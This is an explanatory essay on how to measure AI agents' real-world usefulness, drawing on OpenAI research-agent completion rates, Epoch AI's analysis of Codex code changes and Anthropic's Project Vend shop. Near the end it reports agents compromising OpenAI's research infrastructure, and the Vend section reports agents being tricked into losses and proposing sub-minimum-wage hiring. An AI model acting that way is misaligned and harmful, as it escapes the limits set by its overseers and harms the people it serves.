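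OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, measures how often agents finish the work that employees in the company's research organization give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

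Within a single company, agents' success varied greatly between two kinds of technical computer work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. No public benchmark covers the same tasks, so neither figure can be compared with a benchmark score, but a single score could not have predicted both.

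The averages also depend on what researchers delegate. A mix of 30% monitoring and 70% serving code would average 41%, and the reverse mix would average 63%, even if agents improved at neither. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned, which could explain part of the rise from 23% to 46%. An earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that researchers' use of agents had grown in every category since January, with notable increases in monitoring and technical help. It also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the average.

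The way OpenAI judges success adds some uncertainty. For the September figures, an AI system classified each task's outcome, and the published rates leave out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. OpenAI has since updated the method. If it still excludes such tasks, and they make up a fifth of the total, then with a 46% success rate on the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

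High-level planning hardly counts toward agents' success rate because it was still a minimal fraction of what they produced for OpenAI's researchers in August. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed for the November report criticized agents' research judgement. If researchers seldom ask agents to decide which experiments are worth running, that poor judgement will seldom lower the success rate.

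### More accepted code, with no record of failures

Records of code changes in a working software project suggest that agents have become useful well beyond tests. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes merged from April 2025 to June 2026 into the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, focusing on 41 core contributors. Each merged change had already met the project's own standard. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write each change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each change and added up the hours for each contributor on each day.

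In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of these contributor-days contained work that would have taken at least 24 hours without assistance. A year later, the share was 8%. The first figure is based on only 101 contributor-days, but the share fell to about 1% in the following two quarters, so an unusually low starting point probably doesn't explain the increase.

This is good evidence that agents can do more than pass benchmarks, because the changes were whatever the project needed and people accepted them. Epoch AI nevertheless treats the estimated hours as an upper limit on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The judges also disagreed about the hours. On the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

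Merged changes also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they don't include abandoned attempts. An agent that wrote one good change in two could leave the same history as one that wrote one in ten, if users discarded the rest. All the work concerns one software project, whose staff make coding agents and presumably know how to use them. The work is therefore stronger evidence about programming than about office work in general.

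Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examines a similar problem using figures from Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown eightfold. Kwa concludes that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

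OpenAI's September report contains a less formal sign that agents are competent at unlisted tasks. Colleagues said that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Several teams that held sessions to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them to concentrate on other improvements to its systems. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask for technical support. Public benchmarks can't include those private systems, but command-line benchmarks test related skills, so the success shows moderate transfer rather than a wholly new ability.

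### A shop that sold tungsten cubes at a loss

Project Vend has the weakest design of these cases, with one business and no comparison group, but it gave its agent the widest range of problems. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company and its partner Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, named Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers.

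Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius" to run such a business, but it expected better tools and models to fix most of the agent's failures.

The second phase partly confirmed this. By December 2025, according to a further report, *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius had moved to newer models and the business had spread to New York and London. The business now rarely had a losing week. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and check prices in a web browser. Anthropic also made it research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them, and considers this one of the most effective changes.

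Several of the early losses thus had little to do with unfamiliar kinds of task. Pricing snacks is the core of the job, and Claudius did it badly partly because it lacked information and a procedure. Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so it is unknown how much each change helped. The job had also become easier, because Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

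Another addition, an AI manager named Seymour Cash, seems to have helped little. Discounts fell by about 80% after its arrival, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that both agents were lenient because they were trained to be helpful.

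Other failures came from problems that few designers would have put in a test of shopkeeping. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at less than California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the manager, Claudius accepted one employee's unsupported claim that a whole part of the company had backed a particular name. It then announced that another employee, who had suggested the name, had been elected chief executive.

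Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated test of the same sort of business. Anthropic's second report gives no Vending-Bench scores, so the simulation and the real shop can't be compared financially. Anthropic says that simulations are limited and that the real shop exposed the agents to situations nobody had planned. A simulator could easily add onion contracts now that one has come up, but the next surprise would probably be different.

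Many of the employees who bought from Claudius were trying to trick it, partly for fun and partly to find its flaws, and Anthropic later invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to do the same. Claudius handled honest transactions much better. Customers at an ordinary shop would try fewer tricks per sale, so the failures show which mistakes the agent could make but probably exaggerate how often it would make them.

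### Users choose the tasks

The OpenAI and Vend results depend on the mix of requests, just as an ALFWorld score depends on its mix of chores. But in a workplace the users set the mix, and kinds of tasks they never delegate don't affect the success rate.

Users who learn what an agent does well will delegate more of it, which raises the success rate without any change in ability. The rate can also fall while an agent improves. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of reports and 20% of negotiations, and its users give it only reports, so its success rate in use is 90%. If a new version succeeds at half of negotiations, the users may start delegating those too. Once negotiations make up half of the work, the success rate is 70%, although the agent has improved at negotiations and is no worse at reports.

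Measuring an agent's share of all the work avoids part of this problem, because tasks that nobody delegates still count. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the human time they require, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

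A low share still doesn't prove that an agent is incapable of the remaining work. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the cost of errors explains much of the difference between the uses where agents work and those where they don't. A research tool that drafts a report seems more useful to Narayanan than an agent that shops on the web. If a success is worth b to the user and a failure costs c, delegation pays only when

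p > c / (b + c).

If a bad draft loses as much value as a good one adds, an agent has to succeed more than half the time to be worth using. If a wrong purchase loses nine times as much value as a right one adds, the agent has to succeed more than 90% of the time. An agent with an 80% success rate on each task would therefore be worth using only for drafts.

Organizations also restrict agents for reasons unrelated to skill. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning training then fell sharply while teams adapted to new restrictions. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by a further 59% within a week. These security decisions make the amount of research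 completed that summer a poor measure of the agents' ability.

An employer could use domain sampling to find out how an agent would do across a job. Staff would list every task they did in a month, including those they would never think of delegating, and the employer would give the agent a random selection, having it work on copies where a mistake could do harm. The employer would then need to find the cause of each failure. If the agent succeeds once it has the missing files or a better tool, the cause was missing context or equipment. If it still fails, but does well on familiar tasks with the same files and tools, a narrow range of skills becomes the more likely explanation.
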